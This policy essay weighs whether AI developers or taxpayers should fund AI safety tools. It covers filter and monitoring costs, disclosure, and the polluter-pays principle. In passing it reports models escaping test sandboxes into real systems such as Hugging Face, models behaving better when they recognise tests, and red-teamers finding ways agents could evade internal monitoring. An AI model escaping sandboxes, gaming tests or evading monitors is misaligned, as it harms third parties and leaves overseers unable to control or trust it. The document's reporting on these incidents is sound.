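One reason why attackers benefit sooner is that a repair protects only the machines on which somebody installs it. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 computers and each has a 99.5% chance of getting a repair in time. The chance that at least one is left exposed is

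$$1 - 0.995^{1000} \approx 0.993$$

An attacker may need only one unrepaired flaw, so more public money for finding flaws would achieve little if the owners of vulnerable machines were slow to install repairs. The National Academies call for faster responses, better software and stronger everyday security across society. They also warn that incentives are often misaligned with long-term resilience, which is a reason to doubt that owners will make these improvements unprompted.

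GAO reports that defenders also use AI to examine network traffic and search source code for vulnerabilities, but that cost, a shortage of skilled staff and the difficulty of fitting new tools into existing systems hold them back. There are no widely accepted criteria for judging how good generative AI is at attack or defence. This is a serious problem for programmes like the National Cyber Shield, whose managers will have to choose among competing products and later show that their choices worked.

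GAO sets out 16 options for policymakers. They include more places to test AI tools, human approval before an AI system takes a consequential action, a simpler backup for when the AI fails, and better use of basic security practices. In the February attack, a second login check might have done more good than an expensive AI product.

### Detecting faked media

DARPA's Semantic Forensics programme (SemaFor), announced in 2019, paid researchers to detect faked images, video, audio and text. Earlier detectors mostly looked for statistical traces left by editing, which a forger can often remove by compressing or resizing the file. SemaFor's researchers also looked for mistakes of meaning, such as mismatched earrings in a portrait, and worked on the harder problems of determining whether an item came from its supposed source and whether somebody had made it to deceive.

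A developer can help with this work without building the detector. Before the chip company NVIDIA released its image generator StyleGAN3 in 2021, it gave taxpayer-funded SemaFor researchers sample images that only it had, so that they could prepare detectors. Developers can also put a hidden mark in the images their models produce. This makes those images much easier to detect, but it doesn't help detect forgeries made with models that don't add a mark.

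The programme left behind a public catalogue of detection tools and an open research competition, AI FORCE. These are useful, but detectors soon lose accuracy. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested leading free detectors, though not SemaFor's in particular, on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. A standard measure of accuracy was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. The models that make fakes have kept improving since then, so a government that funds a detector should expect to fund further work on it.

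Even an accurate detector can mislead when fakes are rare. Imagine 10,000 videos, of which 100 are fake, and a detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine videos. It flags 90 fakes and 495 genuine videos, so

$$P(\text{fake} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{90}{90 + 495} \approx 15\%$$

A newsroom could use that detector to choose which videos a person should examine, but a website that deleted every video the detector flagged would remove more than five genuine videos for every fake. The cost of this defence includes human examiners, whom newsrooms and websites will usually have to pay themselves.

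### Effects on developers' own spending

Public spending on outside defences could crowd out developers' spending on safeguards inside their products. Baker's imaginary company, which can lose at most $400 billion, illustrates when this is likely, because it stops spending on safety once its own expected loss falls to $8.69 million.

Suppose first that a misused model would do $200 billion of damage and the courts would make the company pay for all of it. The company spends $7.2 million on prevention, stopping when the expected loss is down to $8.69 million. Taxpayers then fund a defence that halves the damage to $100 billion. The company cuts its spending to $1.2 million, because that is now enough to bring the expected loss down to the same $8.69 million. The expected harm is unchanged, and the public defence has saved the company $6 million.

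For a $5 trillion disaster, however, halving the damage to $2.5 trillion does not change the most the company can lose, so it still spends $13.3 million. The expected harm falls from $109 million to $54 million, and the public gets the full benefit. The same is true when investigators could never trace an attack to the company's model, because the company was already ignoring that harm.

On this reasoning, public money for outside defences does the most good against catastrophes whose damage no developer could pay for, and against attacks that nobody can trace. Pandemics fit that description well. The case is weaker for everyday fraud committed with a traceable commercial model, where a government would do better to check that the developer maintains its safeguards before paying for more outside defences.

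## What AI developers already build and pay for

AI developers pay for nearly all the safeguards in their own products. Anthropic alone probably spends several times as much on safety as AISI does, but developers publish so little about this spending that outsiders can only estimate it.

### Safeguards from research to release

A developer needs safeguards long before a model has customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes protections for three stages. During research, OpenAI runs new models in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to isolate them from other systems. When its staff start using a model, the company tests the model's behaviour and monitors it closely. At release, it adds protections against misuse by the public.

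Anthropic uses many of the same tools. Its *Risk Report* (2026) covers model weight security, sandboxes, reviews of proposed changes to the company's code, and classifiers that can block an AI agent's action. Other software later checks records of what the models did for signs of trouble.

Developers use several kinds of test because each can miss something. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) first describes a fixed set of tests, which makes it easy to compare successive models. But a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. OpenAI therefore also monitors models during training and everyday work, and tries to provoke bad behaviour.

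After release, a developer can filter requests and answers, and close an account whose conversations show a pattern of misuse.

A company would want some of these tools even if it cared only about profit. A sandbox stops a faulty experiment from damaging the company's own computers, and code reviews catch ordinary bugs as well as sabotage.

### The price of one filter

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on its filter against weapons requests. Cunningham and colleagues retrained Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to serve as the stronger check that now follows a probe that uses little computing power. Their paper compares four designs.

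| Design | Added computing (first version = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack queries | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

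Testers found about one serious weakness for every 53,000 attack queries on the first version of the filter, and one for every 198,000 on the latest. Because these discoveries are so rare, the rates give only a rough idea of how much stronger the filter has become. Anthropic acknowledges that one participant or team in a bounty programme on the first version found a universal jailbreak.

The fall in cost is much more certain. The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the first version's 23.7% overhead, so the latest version adds about 0.8%, close to Anthropic's own figure of roughly 1%. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on computing to answer customers would pay an extra $237 million for the first version and about $10 million for the latest. Savings that large give a developer a strong commercial reason to pay for this kind of engineering itself.

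False refusals also cost a developer money, because they annoy paying customers. The latest version refuses one real query in 2,000. Some of those queries may be dangerous, so the false refusal rate is at most that high. The two intermediate designs refused fewer queries, so Anthropic gave up part of the reduction in refusals in return for lower costs and better protection.

The rise in refusals of 0.38 percentage points that Anthropic reported for the first version cannot be compared with these rates. It amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to rule out chance.

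None of these figures measures the benefit to the public, because nobody can count the weapons that a filter stopped people from building. Researchers can count successful attacks in a test, and Sharma and colleagues used a detailed rubric to decide when a forbidden answer was complete enough to count as one.

### Watching the company's own agents

Developers also use AI agents to write code and run experiments, so they need protection against their own models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system in which probes make the first check, as in Anthropic's filter. A second AI model then reviews the agent's activity, and another agent investigates suspicious cases. After a further automated investigation, people decide how to respond.

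This kind of monitoring can cost far more than a filter. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, and that it would not bill customers for this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The 20% applies only to the monitored work, so if that work used a tenth of OpenAI's computing, monitoring would add 2% to the total cost. Monitoring probably costs more than a filter because the job is harder, since the monitor has to judge whether a long series of actions was what the user wanted.

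OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems, and put its largest planned training run on hold. One reason was an incident in July, when models in a hacking test escaped their sandbox and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. A delay like this can lose a developer a lot of time without appearing in a safety budget.

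Even if OpenAI never bills customers for monitoring, monitoring uses computing that could otherwise go to customers or research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking computing from customers with taking it from research on more capable models. Giving customers less computing worsens their service now but doesn't delay more capable models. Cutting the research delays those models, which gives safety researchers longer to prepare but makes customers wait for a better service. Gan finds that it is better to take computing from customers than from research if customers have a lot to gain from the finished technology. If they have less to gain, it makes sense to take computing from research as well.

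In Gan's main simulation, shifting computing power from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These starting probabilities are assumptions, so the simulation cannot show how much safety a real developer would get for its money. But it shows that customers can bear the burden of safety through slower or scarcer service, even when prices stay the same.

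AI developers also pay to investigate accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did. While preparing material for METR, the company came across relevant transcripts that the search had missed, and it then found the fourth case.

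Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no new cases of similar severity. Only the developer could have done this cheaply, because it already had the transcripts and the computers. But Anthropic found the fourth case because it was preparing to show its records to an outsider, so independent review can improve a developer's own checks even before the review starts.

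### Cash, credits and free software

Developers also pay for safety work outside their own products, in three different ways: cash, model credits and staff time.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with more than $10 million for independent research, part of it from philanthropists. Several developers also contribute to the Alignment Project, an international research fund run by AISI.

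Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos in April 2026 so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers could exploit them. Anthropic promised most of its support as credits, worth up to $100 million, and a further $4 million in donations to groups that help the maintainers of open-source software.

AI developers that release free software pay mainly for staff time. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, is a free filter that other companies can add to their own products. Anthropic's Petri, also free, uses one AI model to test another in staged situations and look for bad behaviour.

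| Contribution | Cash | Credits | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million, partly from philanthropists | | Small |
| Anthropic's jailbreak prizes | Up to $15,000 offered | | Checking the entries |
| Project Glasswing | $4 million | Up to $100 million | Technical help |
| AI Cyber Challenge | | $350,000 from each of three developers | |
| Llama Guard and Petri | | | Most of the cost |

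Adding up the columns would be misleading because credits can cost the company that gives them less than their face value. Anthropic's $100 million in credits would cost it $40 million at the 40% rate assumed earlier for the British biosecurity laboratory's credits.

The free tools show that developers publish some useful work even though their rivals benefit too. They may do it to attract researchers, reassure customers or influence future regulation. This is evidence that developers will pay for some shared tools, but it doesn't show whether they pay for enough of them. The AI Safety Fund's initial money would have paid for only one test at the $10 million price assumed in the earlier arithmetic example.

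### The share that goes to safety

In one of the few published figures, Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) also reports that research led by AI agents used about 12%.

Turning the 6% into dollars requires a guess. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the three months from July to September 2026. Part of that went on answering customers and part on research. If $C$ is the total and $r$ is the share used for research and development, the spending on computing for safety is

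$$S = 0.06 \times r \times C$$

If $C$ is $10 billion, an $r$ of 25% gives $150 million for the three months, and an $r$ of 75% gives $450 million. At the same rate, Anthropic would spend between $600 million and $1.8 billion over a full year. These estimates assume that the week in July was typical. They leave out the salaries of safety staff and probably the cost of filtering customers' conversations, since filtering is not research.

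Even a precise figure for Anthropic would be hard to compare with another company's, because developers have no common definition of safety work. A company with a $1 billion research budget might spend $60 million on tests for dangerous abilities and $100 million on teaching its model not to make things up. The second project makes the model safer for a patient who asks about medicine, but it also improves the product. The company could honestly report spending either 6% or 16% of its research budget on safety, depending on whether it counts the second project.

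The unit of measurement also matters. A share of computing would understate work such as interviewing experts and writing rules, which may need many people but little computing, while a share of staff would understate monitoring, which needs a lot of computing and few people.

Developers also choose what to disclose. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, for example, describes a voluntary scheme for publishing cases in which a model behaved in ways the company did not intend. The scheme began with six reports. Such reports help outsiders understand what goes wrong, but they do not disclose spending. A company would have an incentive to classify as much spending as possible as safety if it were under pressure to look responsible, and as little as possible if it wanted to look lean to investors.

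### Public and company budgets

Reuters reported that Anthropic's operating expenses were more than $12 billion in 2025. Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* gives consistent figures, with revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and an operating loss of over $8 billion. Computing and infrastructure accounted for $7.33 billion of the operating expenses.

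Costs have risen quickly since then. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), an article on the company's share prospectus. Its operating expenses were therefore about $17 billion.

| Budget | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Up to $10 million | 2026 financial year |
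| AISI, before the extra £120 million | About $80 million | Each year from 2026/27 |
| Anthropic's computing for safety research (rough estimate) | $600 million to $1.8 billion | One year at the July to September rate |
| Anthropic's operating expenses | More than $12 billion | 2025 |
| Anthropic's operating expenses | About $17 billion | First half of 2026 |

At its 2026 rate, Anthropic spends as much as AISI's planned yearly budget in about 21 hours. The $4 million in cash it promised under Project Glasswing equals about one hour of its spending. These comparisons are good evidence of what the company could afford. They are a poor measure of how much Anthropic and AISI each do for safety, because most of Anthropic's money pays for computers used to train its models and serve customers.

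Safety spending is a fairer basis for comparison. On the rough estimate, Anthropic's computing for safety research alone costs between 7 and 22 times as much as AISI. That spending makes Anthropic's own models safer, but even a very large safety budget at one developer may produce no independent evidence about a rival's models. AISI can test several developers' models and warn the public about all of them.

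Anthropic's reported losses are weak evidence that it cannot pay more. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports a net loss of $42 billion for 2025, but $34 billion of that was an accounting charge. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company has $131 billion on hand.

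Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to pay real costs for safety. This is one commentator's interpretation of a document written to sell shares, and Anthropic may act differently than it tells investors. But it is a reason not to assume that Anthropic's current voluntary spending will continue once it has public shareholders.

### What outsiders can check

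Developers pay most of the cost of safeguards in their own products. Public bodies have contributed basic research, expertise on nuclear weapons and some of the tests, but developers pay for the engineers and computers that run the safeguards every day, though they may recover some of this from customers. The critics' complaint that taxpayers pay to make commercial models safe is therefore much weaker for filters and internal monitoring than for public testing.

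It is much harder to check whether developers spend enough, although outside reviewers have examined some of their safeguards. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from their internal AI agents, reported in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

OpenAI later let one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, examine its monitoring for three weeks. The two employees could read its code and internal documents and interview about a dozen staff. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, found several ways AI agents could have avoided the monitoring. OpenAI says it has since fixed every flaw affecting its working safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*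 (2026). OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and to all evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report with less access, relying only on an internal version of the document. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. The review was published without redactions, but Anthropic had the right to veto it, so METR needed the company's consent to publish its criticism.

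That consent mattered a great deal in a later assessment, when METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the removals mean that readers have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing much of the evidence.

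METR could still publish a disagreement with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from models available in mid-July were low, but thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can therefore check some of a developer's safeguards when the developer agrees to the check and its terms.

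These reviews test whether safeguards work, not whether a developer spends enough. To judge the spending, an outsider would need to know how much each extra dollar reduces the risk, which the 6% figure doesn't show. A small budget could be enough for a model with limited abilities but far too small for its successor. If METR is right that limited abilities were the main reason for the low risk at Anthropic, the company's safeguards will have to improve as its models become more capable.

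Better disclosure would at least make the spending easier to compare. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they divide their computing, how much research AI does, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor such figures, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. They could check the 6% estimate and find out which projects it includes. Comparing it with OpenAI's or Google's spending would require those companies to use the same definition and let somebody check their figures too.

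## The argument that developers should pay, and the replies

Developers can afford to pay more for safety tools, but that does not settle whether they should. The argument that they should has four premises:

1. Developers create the risk by training powerful models and putting them to use.
2. They earn the profits from those models.
3. They know the models best, so they are in the best position to make them safe.
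4. They can add the cost of safety to their prices, so the people who use AI end up paying for it.

The conclusion is that taxpayers should not fund the safety tools that an AI product needs.

The claim about knowledge is mostly right. A blog post from the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025) describes companies as better placed to govern safety than regulators, who are slow and short of resources. But Anthropic could not have built its nuclear filter without the US government's list of warning signs. And even when a developer knows how to build a tool, someone else could pay for it.

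The claim about prices depends on competition. At its rate for the first half of 2026, Anthropic takes in about $32.6 billion a year. If it lost no customers, it could cover AISI's planned budget of about $80 million by raising prices about 0.25%. A company whose customers could easily switch to a free open-weight model would have to take more of the cost out of its profits. Most critics would be content for shareholders to pay, so their argument doesn't really depend on the claim about prices.

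The conclusion applies only to tools "that an AI product needs", and people can disagree about which tools those are. A filter on a commercial chatbot clearly qualifies and a vaccine factory does not, but a government's test of a new model is somewhere in between.

### The polluter pays principle

The principle behind this argument comes from environmental policy. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, issued the first international statement of it on 26 May 1972, in its *Guiding Principles concerning International Economic Aspects of Environmental Policies*. Under these principles, the polluter bears the cost of the pollution controls that public authorities decide on, and the price of the polluter's goods should reflect that cost.

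Governments wanted the polluter-pays principle partly to protect trade. If one country paid for its steelworks' smoke filters and its neighbour did not, the first country's steel would be cheaper even if its steelworks were no better run. The OECD later explained in *The Polluter-Pays Principle as It Relates to International Trade* (2002) that the original principle mainly meant that governments should not subsidise pollution control, and that it did not require polluters to pay anyone.

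The 1972 polluter-pays principle applies only after a public authority has decided what the polluter must do. In the United States, the government's hacking tests for AI are voluntary, so a developer that declines them breaks no rule and has no required measure to pay for. Critics who want developers to pay on this principle therefore need governments to set requirements first.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on the Implementation of the Polluter-Pays Principle* (1974) also accepts that public aid for experiments with new pollution-control technology can be compatible with the principle. By analogy, a government could fund research on detecting Trojans in AI models and still expect companies to pay for using the finished detector.

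The closest match to AI is probably the OECD's *Application of the Polluter-Pays Principle to Accidental Pollution* (1989), under which the operator of a hazardous site pays for reasonable precautions that the authorities introduce before any accident. The authorities normally fund their own prevention work from the general budget, but they may charge hazardous sites a fee for it. Operators may also share some of the financial risk through insurance or a common fund.

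Many governments later went further and charged polluters for clean-up, compensation and other damage. The OECD calls this the polluter-pays principle "in a broad sense". It withdrew the 1972 text on 8 November 2023, but the principle also appears in several treaties, the 1992 Rio Declaration and the Swiss constitution.

### Where AI fits the principle badly

Nobody can measure a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster the way an inspector measures sulphur from a chimney, so developers and governments may sincerely disagree about the risk. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) found that taxes on harm do not produce the best result when beliefs about the risk differ and the regulator cannot observe what developers expect.

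A simple example shows why. Suppose a disaster would do harm $H$, and a government plans to charge the developer an amount $T$ if it happens. The government puts the chance of disaster at $p$ and the developer puts it at $q$. The developer will take the risk as seriously as the government does only if

$$qT = pH, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T = \frac{p}{q}\,H$$

Suppose an accident would cause $1 billion in harm, and the government puts its probability at 1% while the developer puts it at 0.1%. The charge for causing the accident would have to be $10 billion for the developer to expect to pay as much as the government expects the harm to cost. The government cannot calculate that charge without knowing the developer's estimate, and a company with less than $10 billion to lose would ignore part of it anyway.

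Guerreiro and colleagues propose instead that the regulator first decide whether a model can be released immediately or must go through trials, and then use any trial results to decide whether to allow its public release. Charging the developer for the trials would avoid the problem with beliefs, because the developer would pay the same amount however safe it thought its model was.

Another difficulty is that much of the harm from AI comes from third parties who misuse a model. The OECD did not define "polluter" in the 1970s because it seemed obvious that the polluter was whoever controlled the polluting activity. The European Commission defined the term more broadly in 1975 to include anyone who "creates conditions leading to such damage". That could cover both a developer whose model helps a criminal break into a network and the network's owner, who left it with weak passwords.

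Under the OECD's 1989 text, a third party who is liable for an accident repays the operator for the cost of controlling the resulting pollution. This is little help to the operator when the third party is a criminal who is in hiding or has no money.

One reason to charge developers anyway is that they can prevent far more misuse than anyone else. The forum post *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* argues that some users of a popular product will always misuse it, even when the consequences for them are serious. If 100 million people use a model and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of misusing it dangerously on a given day, there will be about ten cases a day. Only the developer can realistically reduce that total. The argument is strongest for careless users, because a determined criminal can look for a less protected model.

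Some harmful models have no customers. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the models that attacked Hugging Face and government websites in Australia and the United States were still in testing. The 1972 principle relies on prices to reflect the cost, and an unreleased model has no price. A large developer can still pay out of its income from other models. The 1989 text is a better guide for a university or start-up with nothing on sale, because it requires the operator of a dangerous site to pay for precautions whether or not it sells anything.

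### Whether public money replaces private money

Critics' second argument, which does not depend on fairness, is that public money can replace money developers would have spent anyway. An article from the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours small government, explains how this can happen even when an agency is careful. Officials who fund the most commercially promising proposals will tend to pick projects that companies were willing to finance themselves. The projects then succeed, and the programme looks effective although it has changed little.

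Economists have studied this crowding out for decades, mostly in ordinary commercial research. David, Hall and Toole (1999) surveyed 35 years of studies and called the findings "ambivalent".

One of the clearest cases of public money crowding out private spending is the Small Business Innovation Research programme, through which US agencies give research grants to small companies. In *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, Wallsten (2000) found that each dollar of grant replaced a dollar of the company's own research spending, and that the grants did not increase employment. Companies that do more research also win more grants, which can make grants look more effective than they are, so he used a model with several equations to separate this from the effect of the grants themselves.

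Wallsten's result was unusual. *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies* (Dimos and Pugh, 2016) combined 52 studies and rejected the idea that subsidies generally crowd out private research. It also found no sign that subsidies draw in much extra private money.

*The relative effectiveness of R&D tax credits and R&D subsidies* (Dimos, Pugh and colleagues, 2022) collected 347 estimates of the effect of subsidies and 251 of the effect of tax credits, and corrected for the tendency of journals to publish striking results. A dollar of either kind of support led companies to spend about 7.5 cents more of their own money on R&D. Only 8.4% of the subsidy estimates showed public money crowding out private spending.

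Supporters of public research often give higher figures. ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, cites an OECD study in which each dollar given to companies led to $1.70 of research in total. If $a$ is the change in private spending for each public dollar, a programme that costs $G$ changes total research by

$$\Delta R = G(1 + a)$$

The table applies this to a $10 million programme.

| Evidence | $a$ | Change in companies' own spending | Change in total research |
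|---|---|---|---|
| US small-business grants | −1 | −$10 million | None |
| Combined studies of subsidies and tax credits | 0.075 | +$0.75 million | +$10.75 million |
| OECD study | 0.7 | +$7 million | +$17 million |

The middle row has by far the most evidence behind it. In that case, public money neither replaces private money nor attracts much of it, so a government that spends $10 million gets roughly $10 million more research. That is a good result if the research is worth having, but it doesn't support claims that public money "unlocks" large private investment.

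Military research may have a larger effect. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) isolated the effect of public money by using changes in defence research budgets, which often have little to do with an industry's commercial prospects. They found that a 10% rise in government-funded research increased private research by roughly 5%.

These studies are about money for companies' own research, so they are most relevant to programmes such as the British challenge fund for cybersecurity innovators and less relevant to AISI, which mostly spends its money on its own staff and tests. They also measure only spending, so they would not show whether a developer had kept its safety budget the same but moved the money to projects that help it sell more.

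The risk of crowding out also depends on the tool. A public grant for filters or weight security could easily replace money developers would have spent themselves, while a grant for basic research has less private spending to replace. Dimos and colleagues found some evidence that subsidies draw in less private money in high-technology industries than in others.

Salaries are a further problem. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used US wage data to show that federal research spending raises scientists' pay, because the number of scientists changes slowly. Other companies then pay more for the same staff and do less research. He concluded that the usual estimates of research policy's effects may be 30% to 50% too high. If so, a programme that seems to add $10 million of research would add between $6.7 million and $7.7 million.

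This probably applies strongly to AI safety, where few people have the necessary skills and leading developers compete to hire them. If AISI hires a researcher who would have worked on safety at Anthropic, the country gains an independent tester, but the total amount of safety work hardly changes. This should be less of a problem with public money for doctoral students, like those at the Laboratory for AI Security Research, because it increases the number of trained people.

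### Who says that developers should pay

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, is one of the most prominent people to say that developers are responsible for AI's risks. On 15 September 2026, he told a congressional committee that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build (Wright, 2026, *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). A week later, Pringle quoted him as calling the Hugging Face attack the "responsibility of the OpenAI management". In October, when an interviewer mentioned that AI executives were asking for regulation, Bessent replied, "Well, then they should slow down" (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

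These remarks were about liability for harm, not the budget for safety tools, and Bessent's government pays for CAISI and offers developers free hacking tests. It is also unclear how much his approach would make developers pay. The White House wants to keep AI safe through lawsuits instead of new rules, but experts say US law may not cover AI agents that go out of control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

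Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture and co-founded the research group EleutherAI, made a different argument at a conference in April 2024. He said that "it's not the responsibility of oil companies to solve climate change", Pringle (2024) reported in *Asking Big Tech to police AI*. He thinks governments should stop oil companies from causing the damage, or at least make them pay to clean it up, and should treat AI companies the same way. Leahy and Bessent would both make companies pay for damage, but Leahy wants elected governments to write the rules, while Bessent's administration has rejected new federal ones. Leahy's comparison also does not settle who should pay to prevent the damage.

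Two American law professors come closer to the full argument. Gabriel Weil compares advanced AI to dynamite and pet tigers, whose owners have to compensate anyone who gets hurt, even if the owners were careful (Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*). Solove (2026), in *AI's Tax on Society*, complains that AI companies push costs onto everyone else, such as higher electricity bills and the hours that schools spend dealing with students' misuse of AI. He wants companies to bear these costs so that the market can show which uses of AI are worth having. Solove does not discuss government safety testing, but by his reasoning, free tests would be another cost that the public bears for the industry.

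Developers' best-known requests to the US government in September 2026 were not for money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety together, and Altman wanted governments to put guardrails around the technology. Companies further down the supply chain, such as Workday, and a software trade association made the clearest request for public money when they signed the April letter asking Congress to give CAISI more funding.

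A company can also seek public support through protection from liability, which can work much like a subsidy without appearing in any budget. According to Wright, OpenAI backed a bill in Illinois that would protect AI developers from liability for "critical harms", including the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. Such a law would leave victims, insurers or taxpayers with costs that a court might otherwise make the developer pay.

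Other people favour splitting the cost. In October 2023, a group of leading researchers, including three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, asked companies and governments each to put at least a third of their AI research funding into safety and ethical use (Insurance Journal (2023)). They also wanted companies to be legally liable for reasonably foreseeable and preventable harms. Anthropic estimated that safety took 6% of its research computing in one week of July 2026, far less than a third, although computing is only part of a research budget.

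### Objections and replies

Many people think protecting model weights from foreign spies is part of national defence, which taxpayers already fund through armies and intelligence agencies. The OECD's 1989 text excludes military and nuclear sites from its rules on hazardous installations, which is a precedent for treating security differently.

Critics can reply that a bank pays for its own vault even though the police are a public service. The developer also owns the asset that the spies want. Suppose protection against ordinary criminals costs a developer $50 million a year, and protection against a foreign intelligence service costs $200 million. The foreign threat is then at most a reason for taxpayers to help with the extra $150 million. A sensible division would have the state pay for what only it can do, such as finding out which groups are planning attacks, while the developer pays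 for its own chips and guards.

If only domestic developers had to pay for safety, their foreign rivals would have an advantage. Bessent warned in October that Chinese models can be "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones but come without guardrails. Britain has a more basic problem, because most leading developers are American.

A government can still charge foreign companies that sell to its residents. In the 1980s, the United States taxed certain chemicals, including imported ones, to fund cleaning up polluted sites. European governments complained that making the imported chemicals had caused no pollution in America. A trade panel ruled in 1987 that the rules on taxing imports allowed a country to follow the polluter pays principle but did not require it to. Those rules cover goods, but access to an AI model is usually a service, so the case is only a rough guide.

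This reply fails for a foreign developer that gives its model away and sells nothing in the country. But that exception is a weak reason to exempt the developers a government can reach, especially when the charge would be as small as the quarter of 1% in the earlier example.

**Small firms.** A flat fee of $1 million would take 10% of the revenue of a start-up with $10 million in sales, but about 0.003% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its 2026 rate. Large developers might welcome a fee that kept new competitors out.

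Governments can mostly avoid this by basing the charge on revenue. The OECD's 1974 text also allows temporary help for polluters in severe difficulty, as long as the help does not seriously distort trade. Companies that pay a lower charge should still meet the same safety standard. A small company may train a dangerous model, and because it has less to lose if something goes wrong, it may need testing more than a large one does. Taxpayers could pay for the test if the company cannot.

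After an open-weight model has spread across the internet, it may be impossible to find out who changed it or which copy an attacker used. Charging the makers of closed models for the resulting harm would violate the polluter pays principle, because their models did not cause that harm.

However, a developer, often a large company, trained the original model and chose to publish it. A government could charge that developer for a test before release, while the developer still controls the weights. Exempting open-weight developers from the charge would also give companies a reason to publish models that nobody can take back. The objection is much stronger for later work, such as repairing flaws in modified copies.

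The public gains from safe AI, so perhaps it should share the cost. The OECD's 2002 review accepts that subsidies are sometimes necessary when the market supplies too little of something that benefits other people.

But people also benefit when a factory stops poisoning their river, and few would say they owe the factory money for it. Critics can fairly say that developers should pay to remove risks they created, and that the public should pay for benefits beyond that. In the earlier disease surveillance example, taxpayers would then pay the £100 million a year that a country needs to spend even without AI, and AI developers would pay the extra £30 million.

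### A test for any tool

These replies suggest three questions about each tool: who benefits from it, who can prevent the harm most cheaply, and whom a government can charge. Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply should usually do the work. Those who benefit or who created the risk should pay for it, as far as the government can charge them. The European Commission took a similar view of pollution in 1975, when it recommended placing the cost wherever that worked best administratively and economically and did most for the environment.

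| Tool | Who benefits | Who can prevent the harm most cheaply | Whom a government can charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons filter on a commercial model | The public, and the developer to a lesser extent | The developer | The developer |
| Hacking test before a model's release | The public, owners of networks and the developer | One tester that serves all developers | The developer, if the law requires the test |
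| Security checks on open models used by scientists | Scientists and the bodies that fund them | One team that shares its results | Mainly the funding bodies |

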